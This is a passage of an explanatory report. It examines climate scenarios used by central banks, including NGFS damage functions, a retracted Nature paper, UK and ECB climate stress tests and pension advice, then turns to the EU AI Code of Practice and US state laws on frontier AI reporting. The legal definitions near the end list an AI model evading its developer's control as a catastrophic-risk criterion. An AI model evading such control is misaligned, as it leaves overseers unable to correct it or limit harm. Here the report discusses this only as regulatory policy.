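*share of output left = 1 ÷ (1 + (T ÷ 20.46)² + (T ÷ 6.081)^6.754)*

The last term grows from less than 0.01 at 3°C to about 0.9 at 6°C, which is enough to cut output in half.

| Warming | Output lost, DICE | Output lost, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | About 2% | About 3% |
| 4°C | About 4% | About 9% |
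| 6°C | About 8.5% | About 50% |

The two functions nearly agree at 3°C, so data from today's much smaller warming can hardly show which is right at 6°C. Weitzman assumed the 50 per cent damage at 6°C, and the 8.5 per cent from DICE is an extrapolation from milder conditions.

The NGFS used neither function. Its fourth release, in 2023, used one by Kalkuhl and Wenz (2020), and its fifth used one by Kotz and co-authors (2024). Both were estimated from the past economic growth of regions within countries. The NGFS also measures damage relative to the temperature in 2020, because it assumes that economic output already reflects the effects of earlier warming. Its percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table. In an explanatory note from January 2024, the NGFS (2024) distanced itself from models like Nordhaus's and warned against using its scenarios to calculate an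 "optimal" level of warming, because the scenarios leave out too many kinds of harm.

### The charge that the scenarios are too mild

Critics have several separate complaints, and the NGFS accepts the facts behind most of them.

One criticism is that the scenarios leave out tipping points, levels of warming that trigger changes in the climate system that may be irreversible, such as the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet. The NGFS's *General questions* confirms that its damage function also omits feedback effects, in which warming causes further emissions, as when melting permafrost releases methane. A function estimated from past data cannot easily include events that have not yet happened. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that the NGFS acknowledged the lack of tipping points when it presented the fourth release.

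The NGFS replied in its January 2024 note that these effects are hard to quantify and that some of the worst would take a very long time to arrive. It called its pathways "middle-of-the-road" and advised users to adjust them if they were interested in extreme outcomes. The point about timing is reasonable for a bank looking ten years ahead and for ice sheets that would take centuries to melt, but it is less convincing for scenarios that run to 2100. In November 2025 the NGFS published a note on the science of tipping points that explored ways to include them in its work.

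The long-term scenarios also treat disasters one at a time, although real ones can coincide. The jam maker's €500,000 in cash would cover a flood that cost €400,000, but not in a year when a ruined harvest had already used up the money. If the company then had to close, the total damage would exceed the sum of the two losses. The NGFS recognised the problem in a 2023 note on compound risks, which offered initial guidance but did not change the scenarios.

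**Losses that arrive too smoothly.** The energy models calculate in steps of several years, usually five, so a crisis that lasts a single year can disappear between them. The damage function then adds losses along a smooth temperature path, a feature that Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* criticises. The fifth release puts the loss under Current Policies at about 15 per cent of world output in 2050. If the loss builds up evenly over 25 years, the annual reduction is:

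*1 − 0.85^(1/25) = 0.0065, or about 0.65 per cent a year*

Suppose the damage cuts annual economic growth from 2.5 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. After 25 years, the economy is 58 per cent larger than at the start, instead of 85 per cent larger. That loss of income is large and, unlike the loss from most recessions, permanent. But output never falls, so the scenario never produces the sudden wave of job losses and bankruptcies that hurts banks. A smooth scenario can therefore be an easy test for a bank even if it describes a much poorer world. The jam maker, for example, could repay a five-year loan before most of the damage arrived.

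Carbon Tracker also questions how the scenarios model the transition to low-carbon energy. It finds that the oil price rises in every NGFS scenario, even though demand should fall sharply in those that limit warming. Its head of oil and gas, Mike Coffin, called this result "very surprising". If the projected prices are too high, the scenarios understate the risk to oil companies and the banks that lend to them.

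**Medians in place of extremes.** The main estimates in the fifth release combine the median temperature with the median damage. Suppose an emissions path had a 90 per cent chance of leading to 3°C of warming and a 10 per cent chance of leading to 6°C. The median would be 3°C, where Weitzman's function gives a loss of about 3 per cent. At 6°C the loss would be 50 per cent, so the average loss, weighted by likelihood, would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 50, or 7.7 per cent. With the DICE function the average would be only about 2.7 per cent, because the gap between the median and average loss is smaller when the damage function is less steep.

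The NGFS also publishes results from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so users who want a harsher case can find one. Earlier releases used more adverse assumptions in the main estimates because the NGFS thought the old damage function was likely to understate losses. It dropped those assumptions when it adopted the new damage function. *Recalibrating climate risk*, a report on damage functions, recommends that central banks emphasise extreme risks and report ranges instead of single estimates. The ranges matter because a busy risk department will probably use the headline number.

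The scenarios also leave out financial panic. The energy models have no financial sector, so a credit crunch cannot interrupt the investment they assume. In a crisis, lenders that had lost money on flooded property might cut lending to everyone, and the jam maker could fail after a good harvest because its bank would not renew a loan. This is a serious omission for central banks, since financial stability is one of their main responsibilities. The Sustainable Finance Lab's *NGFS climate scenarios underestimate the impact of climate change* favours models that don't assume the economy tends towards a balance, including agent-based models, which simulate many separate firms and households. It responds to an earlier release of the scenarios and calls that release's losses of 15 to 20 per cent in 2100 "almost certainly a lower bound".

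The NGFS generally answers that its scenarios are a starting point. The January 2024 note describes them as "robust but non-exhaustive" and tells users to add whatever their own analysis needs. In a survey by the NGFS and the Financial Stability Board, more than half of the financial authorities that had used the scenarios had adjusted them. The two bodies also warned in November 2022 that climate exercises might understate the risks.

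The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should make the scenarios harsher. Leaving this to users makes more sense for a central bank with its own modellers than for a company under a disclosure rule, which would have to pay for extra work to publish a worse result than its competitors. Finance chiefs as reluctant as those in the British interviews could easily use an official scenario as a reason to do no more.

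On 7 May 2025 the NGFS responded to some of the criticism with its first short-term scenarios, which run to 2030. Responsible Investor's *NGFS releases first short-term climate scenarios* notes that they include feedback loops and compound physical risks. One of the four, Disasters and Policy Stagnation, focuses on extreme weather. A horizon of three to five years is closer to that of banks' ordinary stress tests, and it can capture sudden losses of confidence that long-term averages hide. However, the short-term and long-term scenarios come from different models, and Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS short term scenarios for central banks supervisors* notes that the NGFS itself says they have "limited comparability", so a bank cannot simply attach a short-term crisis to the beginning of a long-term scenario.

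### The charge that climate scenarios are too extreme

Other critics think climate research exaggerates. The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. has long argued that researchers rely too heavily on RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions and a large expansion of coal. He considers it implausible, given how energy use and climate policy have developed, and objects when studies present it as business as usual.

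This criticism applies only partly to the NGFS, whose hottest scenario reaches 3.0°C, well below the warming usually associated with RCP8.5. But the NGFS did use RCP8.5 climate simulations to fit its damage function and to estimate droughts. It needed simulated years hot enough to cover the whole range of temperatures, and it argues that damage depends on how warm the world becomes, not on how quickly it gets there. If so, using RCP8.5 this way does not imply that such emissions are likely. The argument is weaker if people adapt over time, since a farmer who has 70 years to prepare for 3°C should lose less than one with 40.

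Pielke's objection is about how much carbon people will emit, and Weitzman's was about how badly the climate and the economy might react. The two objections are compatible, because a severe scenario can start from moderate emissions and assume that the climate proves unusually sensitive or that harvests fail more often than expected.

Some of the NGFS's omissions also make its losses too large. The damage function leaves out long-term adaptation, such as irrigation or new crop varieties. Over 25 years the jam maker's growers could plant fruit that tolerates drought, but under the function they respond to heat much as regions did in the past. When the fifth release appeared, *New NGFS scenarios*, an analysis by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, placed the release's damage estimates in the upper range of the published research, though not at the very top. By then "too mild" no longer fairly described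 the headline losses, although the scenarios still left out crises and tipping points.

### The new damage function and the paper behind it

The new damage function raised the NGFS estimate of lost world output in 2050 between the fourth and fifth releases, from 2 per cent to 7 per cent under Net Zero 2050 and from 5 per cent to 15 per cent under Current Policies. The size of the increase depends on which fourth-release figure is used, because in January 2024 the NGFS had described that release's loss under Current Policies as "up to 14%", presumably an upper estimate. Chronic physical damage grew by a factor of two to four, depending on the scenario.

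The new function came from *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz et al.), published in *Nature* in 2024. The paper compared economic growth in regions within countries with local changes in five aspects of the climate: average temperature, day-to-day temperature variation, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rainfall. The earlier function used only average temperature. The paper then applied the resulting relationships to projections from 21 climate models. The NGFS needed a simpler formula for each country to use in its scenarios, so the modellers fitted a curve linking the projected losses to global temperature. A quadratic curve, the same general type as in DICE, fitted better than a straight line and almost as well as a more complicated curve. This showed that the formula summarised the projections well, but it did not test whether the projections were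 right.

Most of the increase came from the paper's finding that climate shocks keep reducing output for years. If a hot year cuts a region's output by 1 per cent, and the region loses another 0.5 per cent in each of the next four years, the total loss is about 3 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Kotz and co-authors found that temperature effects lasted up to ten years. The NGFS documentation cites earlier research in which small changes in this persistence altered the final damage by a factor of about ten.

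The NGFS (2024) put the new function "at the core of this release" of its scenarios and warned that the range of uncertainty was wide.

In August 2025 the NGFS told users that the paper had attracted formal criticism at *Nature*. The NGFS added in its notice on the fifth release that Kotz and co-authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results", but that the revision had not yet been peer reviewed. *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The NGFS (2025) described two main criticisms in a statement that day.

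The first was that the results changed when the critics removed one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. A few bad figures can greatly change an average. If nine regions each lose 0.5 per cent of output in a hot year and faulty records show a tenth losing 9.5 per cent, the average loss is 1.4 per cent, almost three times the loss in each of the other nine.

The second was that the paper may have understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and economic fortunes. Ten adjoining districts hit by the same drought are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and treating them as independent makes the uncertainty range too narrow.

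The retraction removed the main support for the 15 per cent figure, but it did not show that climate damage is small. It also gave no new support to the 5 per cent figure from the older function, which the NGFS had replaced partly because it left out so much. Kotz and co-authors planned to submit a new version of their paper, but the size of the damage remains unsettled.

### Resting a standard on one study

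The NGFS did not withdraw the fifth release, but it asked users to keep the retraction in mind and listed the results that depended on the paper (NGFS, 2025). These results include every NiGEM result and REMIND-MAgPIE run that incorporates physical damage. The retraction did not affect results on transition risk alone, the separate estimates for floods, droughts, heatwaves and cyclones, or the short-term scenarios. Because the NGFS had built its scenarios from separate models, a bank could still use the carbon prices while setting the physical damage aside.

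A replacement takes much longer. The NGFS updates its long-term scenarios every two years, and it promised a revised method in the sixth release, due at the end of 2026. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), a member of the modelling team, is scheduled to work on the release until 31 December, according to PIK's *NGFS VI*. In late October 2026 the NGFS publications page still did not list the new release. For most of the year after the paper's retraction, the latest official scenarios for physical risk therefore still relied on it. Banks could use the figures with a warning, go back to the older, lower ones, or find an alternative themselves.

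The NGFS had been more careful with transition risk, for which it ran three energy models because no single one could be trusted, and treated the differences between them as a measure of confidence. For physical damage, its main results used one function from one paper. The published range reflected the uncertainty that Kotz and co-authors had calculated within their own method, so it could not show how far the results of another sound method might differ. The overview of the fifth release did include a chart comparing the old function with the new. Running two or three damage functions through the whole chain would have given banks less tidy results, but losing one paper would then have removed only one of the estimates.

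The people checking a study should also be different from those who wrote it. The NGFS names Maximilian Kotz and a co-author, Leonie Wenz, among the main modellers of the fifth release, and Wenz had also co-written the earlier damage function. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and the paper had passed peer review at a leading journal. But the NGFS adopted it in the year it was published, before other researchers had much time to test it. The NGFS has since set up an independent scientific advisory committee for future releases.

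A standard could also rely less on any one study by presenting its severe case as an assumption. A supervisor can ask a bank what would happen if national output were 15 per cent lower in 2050, just as the jam maker's bank asks about two ruined harvests in a row. Someone still has to justify choosing 15 per cent over 5 or 30, and research should inform that choice. But if that research were later retracted, the bank's loss calculation would still be valid, because it never relied on 15 per cent being the best estimate.

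## What banks and pension funds reported after using standard scenarios

In its 2021 climate exercise, the Bank of England gave the UK's largest banks and insurers the same three NGFS-based scenarios and checked their results. Pension schemes had looser requirements and mostly bought their models from consultants. Some reported that extreme warming would barely affect their investments.

### The Bank of England's three futures

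Eighteen firms took part, counting the Lloyd's insurance market as one. According to the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), the seven banks and building societies provided about 70 per cent of UK bank lending to households and businesses. The insurers held about 65 per cent of the UK life insurance market and about 60 per cent of the general insurance market, which includes home and motor cover.

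Each scenario ran from 2021 to 2050.

| Scenario | Climate policy | Carbon price per tonne | Warming by 2050 | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Action | Tightens steadily from 2021 | Rises from $30 to almost $900 | 1.8°C | Temporary slowdown |
| Late Action | Tightens suddenly from 2031 | Stays at $30 until 2030, then passes $1,000 | 1.8°C | Short recession, with UK unemployment at 8.5% |
| No Additional Action | Adds nothing to existing policy | Does not rise | 3.3°C | Permanently slower growth |

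The Bank of England made the third scenario harsher than the NGFS version. Scientists would expect 3.3°C of warming only later in the century, but the Bank brought forward the climate projected for 2050–2080 so that firms would have to deal with it within 30 years. It also chose a temperature path at the 90th percentile of projections for a world without new policies. The Bank's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) acknowledges that the scenario still leaves out mass migration and conflict.

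Banks had to estimate their losses on loans, with separate estimates for their largest corporate customers. Insurers estimated changes in the value of their investments and in the claims they would pay. All firms had to assume that their loans and investments stayed as they were at the end of 2020, so no bank could reduce its estimated losses by assuming it would sell its riskiest loans in time. Firms also answered questions about their risk management and described how they would respond to each scenario. In a second round in February 2022, the Bank told them to assume that their losses had doubled and that their competitors were responding in the same way.

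### What the firms calculated

| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' extra loan losses over 30 years | About £85 billion | About £110 billion | Loss rates just over 50% above normal |
| Fall in value of insurers' investments | 8% | 11% | 15% |

The £85 billion figure follows from the Bank's statement that losses were 30 per cent higher under Late Action than under Early Action. Losses averaged 10 to 15 per cent of annual profits across firms and scenarios. The Bank concluded that firms could bear the cost of a transition without much damage to their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

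Under Late Action, banks' loss rates more than doubled. On the banks' own figures, the hottest scenario produced the lowest losses of the three. This was partly because the worst damage would come after 2050, and partly because the banks had modelled physical risk poorly. When the Bank's staff corrected for some of the gaps in that modelling, corporate loss rates in the hottest scenario rose by 40 per cent, which brought banks' total losses to about the same level as under Late Action. Staff also tested more cautious assumptions about flooding and found that the increase in insurers' annual UK losses could be up to four times the increase the firms had submitted.

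Banks using the same scenarios produced different loss estimates. About a fifth of their most significant corporate lending went to customers that also borrowed from another participant, so the Bank could compare estimates for the same company. The most cautious estimate was on average about ten times the least cautious. If two banks had each lent the jam maker €4 million, one might have expected to lose €40,000 and the other €400,000. Some of the gap reflected real differences in the types of loan the banks had made. But the banks also disagreed about whether customers would carry out their plans to cut emissions, which a standard scenario does not settle.

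The Bank had allowed this variety on purpose so that firms would build their own skills, but few banks had done so. Most relied on a small number of outside suppliers, and many general insurers could not adjust a supplier's model to match the weather in the Bank's scenario. Insurers that could find and correct the weaknesses in these models typically arrived at much higher losses, so a firm could look safer because it understood its model less well.

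The common scenarios exposed a contradiction that no firm could have found alone. Banks generally assumed that insurance would cover part of their customers' flood and storm damage. Insurers planned to raise their prices, and their answers implied that about 7 per cent of the households they covered could end up without insurance. A bank might therefore be counting on a flood policy that its customer's insurer does not intend to renew. The Bank of England could not have compared the two sets of answers if each firm had invented its own scenario.

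There is less evidence that the exercise changed firms' strategies. Firms mostly repeated their existing net-zero plans, and they proposed to cut lending to much the same industries whether governments acted early, late or not at all. When the Bank doubled their projected losses, they said they would move faster, but the total amount they wanted to withdraw from carbon-intensive industries hardly changed. A-Team Insight reported that Sarah Breeden, a senior Bank official, later called the exercise "transformative" for revealing hidden risks and building skills. The results support her claim about revealing risks, but the similarity of firms' plans across scenarios suggests that scenario analysis did little to shape them.

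### Why the results did not affect capital

Before the exercise began, the Bank of England ruled out using it to set capital requirements and decided not to publish individual firms' results. It regarded the exercise as a way to learn, because climate modelling was "in its infancy". The calculations left out potential trading losses and did not measure the full effect on each firm's income and capital. In its results, the Bank said that capital rules are a poor tool for cutting emissions, which it considered a job for governments.

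The tenfold spread suggests this decision was sensible. A capital charge based on these estimates would have been highest for the firms with the most cautious models, giving every firm a reason to choose a milder model next time. British finance chiefs resisted publishing damaging scenarios even when they risked only embarrassment. But without consequences, firms were under much less pressure to act, and they could report a large estimated loss and carry on lending as before.

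### The same exercise elsewhere

The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a similar test in 2022. According to its *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022), 41 of the 104 participating banks projected losses. Those 41 banks would lose at least €70 billion in the short-term scenarios, which included a sudden jump in carbon prices, a flood and a drought. The Irish Examiner's *ECB climate stress test flags €70bn risk to eurozone banks* reports that the ECB thought this figure significantly understated actual losses, partly because it ignored the indirect effects of an economic downturn.

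Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking* points out that an ordinary stress test a year earlier had produced losses of almost €400 billion across 50 banks. That is about €8 billion a bank, compared with €1.7 billion in the climate test. The two samples differ, but the gap mostly reflects what the ECB chose to include, and a reader who saw only the climate test's €70 billion total could easily conclude that climate change is a minor risk for banks. The ECB also found the same weakness in strategy as the Bank of England. Its *2022 Climate risk stress test* (2022) reports that banks showed "little differentiation" between long-term scenarios. About 70 per cent of the emissions figures that banks reported for their customers were estimates.

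The US Federal Reserve's 2023 pilot was much smaller, covering six banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. They estimated how climate scenarios would change the credit risk of their loans, and the results had no consequences for capital. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot CSA Exercise Insights* reports that their methods "varied significantly", depending on their business, their data, their views on risk and whether they had done similar exercises abroad.

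In 2024, Canada's federal financial supervisor and Quebec's regulator ran an exercise for banks and insurers of very different sizes, and gave them a common method of calculation along with the scenarios. This removes much of the variation that the Bank of England found, because firms no longer choose their own models.

### What supervisors did next

The Federal Reserve left the NGFS in January 2025, and Responsible Investor's *The blind men and the climate scenario elephant* describes federal regulators as rolling back climate supervision. The ECB said after its 2022 climate stress test that it would consider adding a severe economic downturn to future tests.

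On 3 December 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, replaced its 2019 expectations with stricter ones in *SS5/25* (2025). The PRA now expects banks and insurers to work out whether each part of a borrowed scenario is mild, central or extreme, and to make the whole scenario harsher if they need a severe test. They should allow for whatever the models leave out, such as tipping points, and their boards should understand these limits. When they publish results, they should explain why they chose the scenarios and how uncertain the figures are.

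The PRA also linked climate scenarios to capital again. It still attaches no automatic capital charge to a scenario, but it expects firms to use scenario analysis when assessing how much capital they need, and to hold capital against material climate risks they have not otherwise reduced. Three years after the Bank published its results, firms therefore had more reason to take scenario analysis seriously, but also a stronger incentive to prefer reassuring results.

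Some firms had asked the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) to provide reference scenarios. The PRA's consultation response, *PS25/25* (2025), left the choice of scenarios to firms because they should fit scenarios to their own risks and purposes. It described progress since 2019 as "uneven". It also softened a proposal on reverse stress testing that The European Actuary's *Climate scenario analysis* (2025) had highlighted in the draft. After some firms complained that the reverse tests would be expensive and uninformative, the PRA allowed firms to vary their main assumptions instead.

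A reverse stress test begins with failure and works backwards. The jam maker normally earns €2 million a year, has €500,000 in cash and would pay €3 million to replace a whole harvest. If replacement costs rise in proportion to the fruit lost, its cash runs out when:

*€2 million − (share of harvest lost × €3 million) = −€500,000*

The answer is five-sixths of the harvest. Managers can then ask growers and climate scientists whether a drought could destroy that much fruit in one year. They need evidence about droughts, but they do not need a damage function to estimate how much of the world economy will survive in 2050. This makes the method a useful check on standard scenarios, especially for firms with serious exposure.

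### Pension schemes and the hot world that cost almost nothing

Pension trustees have more reason than bankers to consider the distant future, since a worker who joins a scheme at 25 may still be drawing a pension 65 years later. In October 2021 the UK began requiring trustees of its largest schemes, those with at least £5 billion in assets, to carry out scenario analysis and publish a report. Schemes with at least £1 billion followed a year later. Trustees must analyse at least two scenarios, including one with warming of between 1.5°C and 2°C, but the rules set no minimum severity for the other.

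Trustees are rarely climate modellers, so most schemes turned to investment consultants. The official guidance *Scenario analysis* warned trustees that the models do not make predictions and that their outputs are highly uncertain. Consultants had helped prepare this guidance. The Pensions Climate Risk Industry Group's *Aligning your pension scheme with the TCFD recommendations* lists staff from Aon, Willis Towers Watson and LCP among the group's members.

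In *Loading the DICE against pension funds*, a 2023 report for the think tank Carbon Tracker, the economist Steve Keen argued that pension funds had taken false comfort from the models. According to Burges Salmon's *Climate data shortcomings*, he criticised the suggestion that warming of 2°C to 4.3°C would have only a minimal impact on members' portfolios. His main example was the advice of Mercer, a large consultancy, and he focused particularly on the local government funds that rely on such advice. Councils run these funds, so the 2021 duty on trustees does not cover them, but they use many of the same consultants as the funds it does cover.

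Keen traced the small losses back to economists' damage functions. A simplified calculation shows how an assumption can travel from an academic paper into a pension report. Suppose a consultant uses the function from DICE, in which 4°C of warming costs about 4 per cent of world output, and assumes that the world reaches 4°C in 2100. If the loss builds up evenly over 75 years, annual growth falls by:

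*1 − 0.96^(1/75) = 0.0005, or about 0.05 per cent a year*

The consultant then assumes that investment returns fall by the same amount. A £1 billion fund that would have earned 5 per cent a year now earns 4.95 per cent, so after 30 years it is worth £4.26 billion instead of £4.32 billion. The scheme reports that 4°C of warming would cost it less than 2 per cent of its assets and that its strategy is resilient.

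If 4°C of warming instead halved world output by 2100, the same arithmetic would lower the return to about 4.1 per cent, and the fund would reach only £3.32 billion, a loss of 23 per cent. The fund and the temperature are the same in both calculations, so the result depends almost entirely on the formula that converts warming into lost output, which most readers of the report will never see. Even the second calculation is mild, because it leaves out any market crash.

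*The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), by the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter, found a similar problem across financial services. Some models implausibly showed a very hot world benefiting the economy, while others showed a loss of 65 per cent of output. The economic models largely left out tipping points, sea-level rise and mass migration. The report also warned that scenarios promoted by regulators could encourage groupthink, with firms taking the results too literally.

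Other modelling for pension funds has projected far larger losses. BusinessGreen's *Failed low-carbon transition could wipe one third of pension fund returns* describes a study of 180 funds in which the consultancy Ortec Finance found that high warming could remove about a third of projected returns by 2050. Ortec's figure may be wrong, but when one method produces a negligible loss and another a very large one, a scheme that publishes a single result hides most of the uncertainty.

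### The consultants' defence and the regulator's answer

Mercer objected that Carbon Tracker had given an "incomplete, and therefore misleading" summary of Mercer's analysis, according to IPE's *Report slams pension funds and advisers for false climate assumptions*. Carbon Tracker's *Meet the new climate risk model* says that LGPS Central, which manages money for local government funds, resisted releasing Mercer's advice because disclosure would harm Mercer's commercial interests. The public could therefore read the conclusion in a fund's report but not the advice behind it, which made Mercer's objection hard to judge.

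Carbon Tracker also says consultants argue that even a bad model is better than none. This is sometimes true, because a rough model can lead trustees to discuss a risk they had ignored, much as British companies found their workshops more valuable than the numbers. But it is not true when trustees stop discussing the risk because they have a number. An estimated loss of 2 per cent at 4°C gives them a reason to move on to the next item, when without an estimate they might have asked their adviser what could go wrong.

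The Pensions Regulator, which oversees trustee-run schemes, responded to Keen's report by encouraging trustees to challenge their advisers, as Burges Salmon explains. That is reasonable advice, but trustees would have to find faults in models they bought because they lacked the expertise to build their own. A more practical rule would require each scheme to state the damage function it used and show the result under a harsher one. Trustees could then see the result change from 2 per cent to 23 per cent without needing to know which function was right.

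The Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), one of Britain's largest pension schemes, worked with the University of Exeter on a different approach. *No Time To Lose* (2023) presents four short narratives, with names such as Green Phoenix and Meltdown, focused on the years to 2030. They combine politics, markets and extreme weather, so a bad harvest, a debt crisis and a change of government can all happen in the same narrative. This is closer to what Shell's planners did in the 1970s, and it includes the sudden shocks that a smooth damage function leaves out. The PRA has since accepted that narratives suit remote risks better than elaborate mathematics.

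Even when two pension schemes each write a thoughtful narrative about a meltdown, their losses are hard to compare, and a regulator cannot add them up.

Standard scenarios make reports comparable, especially when everyone also uses the same model, but they put the same errors in every report. Although the tenfold spread in the Bank of England's results was inconvenient, it showed that the estimates were unreliable. If all the banks had used the same damage function, and it had been far too mild, their results would have agreed closely and looked much more trustworthy. When ten pension schemes each report a 2 per cent loss from the same consultant's model, they together provide only one independent estimate.

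## What AI laws and codes already ask frontier developers to report

The jam maker could write in its annual report, "Our strategy is resilient to climate change," but readers would have to take that conclusion on trust. If it instead described a year in which drought ruins the valley's harvest, replacement fruit costs an extra €3 million and the company loses €1 million, a fruit grower could object that replacement fruit would cost more or that droughts now come more often.

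Frontier developers have the same choice as companies reporting climate risk. A developer can write that its new model poses a low risk of aiding a cyberattack, or it can describe how an attack might unfold and where safeguards should stop the attack. The European Union, California and New York already have reporting rules for frontier developers, but only the EU's Code of Practice calls for scenarios, and it does not clearly require developers to publish them.

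### How the EU Code works

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, broadly the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that companies can comply with the Act by other appropriate methods.

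The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules on systemic risk, which require a signatory to work through five steps before it releases a model.

| Step | What the Code requires | What an imagined developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | List the systemic risks the model could create, and add four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation | Cyberattacks on essential services |
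| Write scenarios | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk | A criminal gang uses the model to break into a regional power company and demands a ransom |
| Model the risk | Build on the scenarios with state-of-the-art methods | The attack has five stages, and in tests the model gave real help with two |
| Estimate the risk | Give the probability and severity of harm, in figures or words | Probability "unlikely", severity "high" |
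| Decide | Compare the risk with the developer's own criteria, allowing a safety margin | The model is below the level at which we would hold it back |

The measure on scenarios, a single sentence, lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as they are appropriate, and sets no minimum severity. The developer in the table could therefore choose an attack whose damage engineers repair in a day over one that leaves a region without power for a week in winter. IFRS S2 gives companies similar freedom. The Code narrows that freedom a little at the next step, where the modelling has to take account of test results and other evidence the developer has gathered. A developer whose tests pointed to lasting damage would struggle to justify modelling only the one-day blackout.

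The Code also calls for a probability estimate, which climate scenarios do not include. Developers need some idea of likelihood to decide whether a risk is acceptable. But the Code allows a one-word estimate such as "moderate", which two developers could use for very different risks. The Bank of England could identify the tenfold spread in banks' loss estimates only because the banks had given figures.

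The final step goes further than the climate disclosure rules, which did not require companies to act on what they found. A signatory of the Code may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, but it writes its own criteria for that judgment. It must normally define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and outline the safeguards that each level would require. A comparable rule would make the jam maker limit how much fruit it buys from one valley and stop production if it exceeded that limit, though its managers could set the limit so high that they would never have to stop.

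### Who reads the scenarios

The developer must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, by the time it releases a model. The report justifies the decision to release the model. It contains the risk estimates, the results of the modelling and of all relevant tests, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It also includes any available reports by outside evaluators.

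This list covers the modelling results but not the scenarios themselves. Developers must add any information relevant to understanding the results, so a good report would normally describe the scenarios, but the Code does not explicitly require this. Under IFRS S2, by contrast, companies must disclose their main assumptions but can withhold the results.

One item in the Model Report resembles a reverse stress test. The developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer that relies on a filter to block requests for attack code might list the condition that outsiders find a reliable way around it. If that happens, the developer must update the report. The AI Office can check such a condition without deciding whether the original estimate was right, just as the jam maker's bank can check whether a drought has destroyed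 five-sixths of the harvest.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed. Companies under IFRS S2 may go three to five years between climate scenario analyses. The shorter interval makes sense for AI models because a software update can change their abilities.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and the Office must protect confidential business information under EU law. The public gets much less information. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports when this is needed to reduce risks. A reluctant developer could use that condition to argue that it need not publish a summary.

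Confidential reports can be more candid. At one British company, the prospect of publication made divisions reluctant to bring forward their worst cases. A developer writing only for the AI Office has less reason to hold back, and it can describe a weakness without showing attackers how to exploit it. But outside experts cannot challenge a scenario they have not seen, so most of the pressure to write good ones has to come from the AI Office.

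The AI Office may not have the staff for this. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still requires Meta to assess and reduce systemic risks, but Meta has not committed to using scenarios to do so.

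The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers are four months old, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to judge whether the AI Office will send back reports whose scenarios are too mild.

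### California and New York: who must report on what

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists four main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state, and report serious safety incidents.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. An amendment then replaced much of its text with language similar to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted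 a frontier AI law.

The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Smaller developers of these models must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses.

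The two laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. An analysis by a California Assembly committee gives the threshold for casualties as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The amended New York text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets out the whole definition. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

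- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The state AI laws specify the size of the harm and leave developers to work out how a model might cause it. This is roughly the opposite of New Zealand's climate standard, which specified how hot the world must be in a scenario but not how much a company must lose. The AI laws' harm thresholds are a useful starting point for a minimum severity rule, because an incident that injures three people would not meet the definition. For now, though, the thresholds only determine which risks the laws cover, and developers don't have to describe an incident that meets them.

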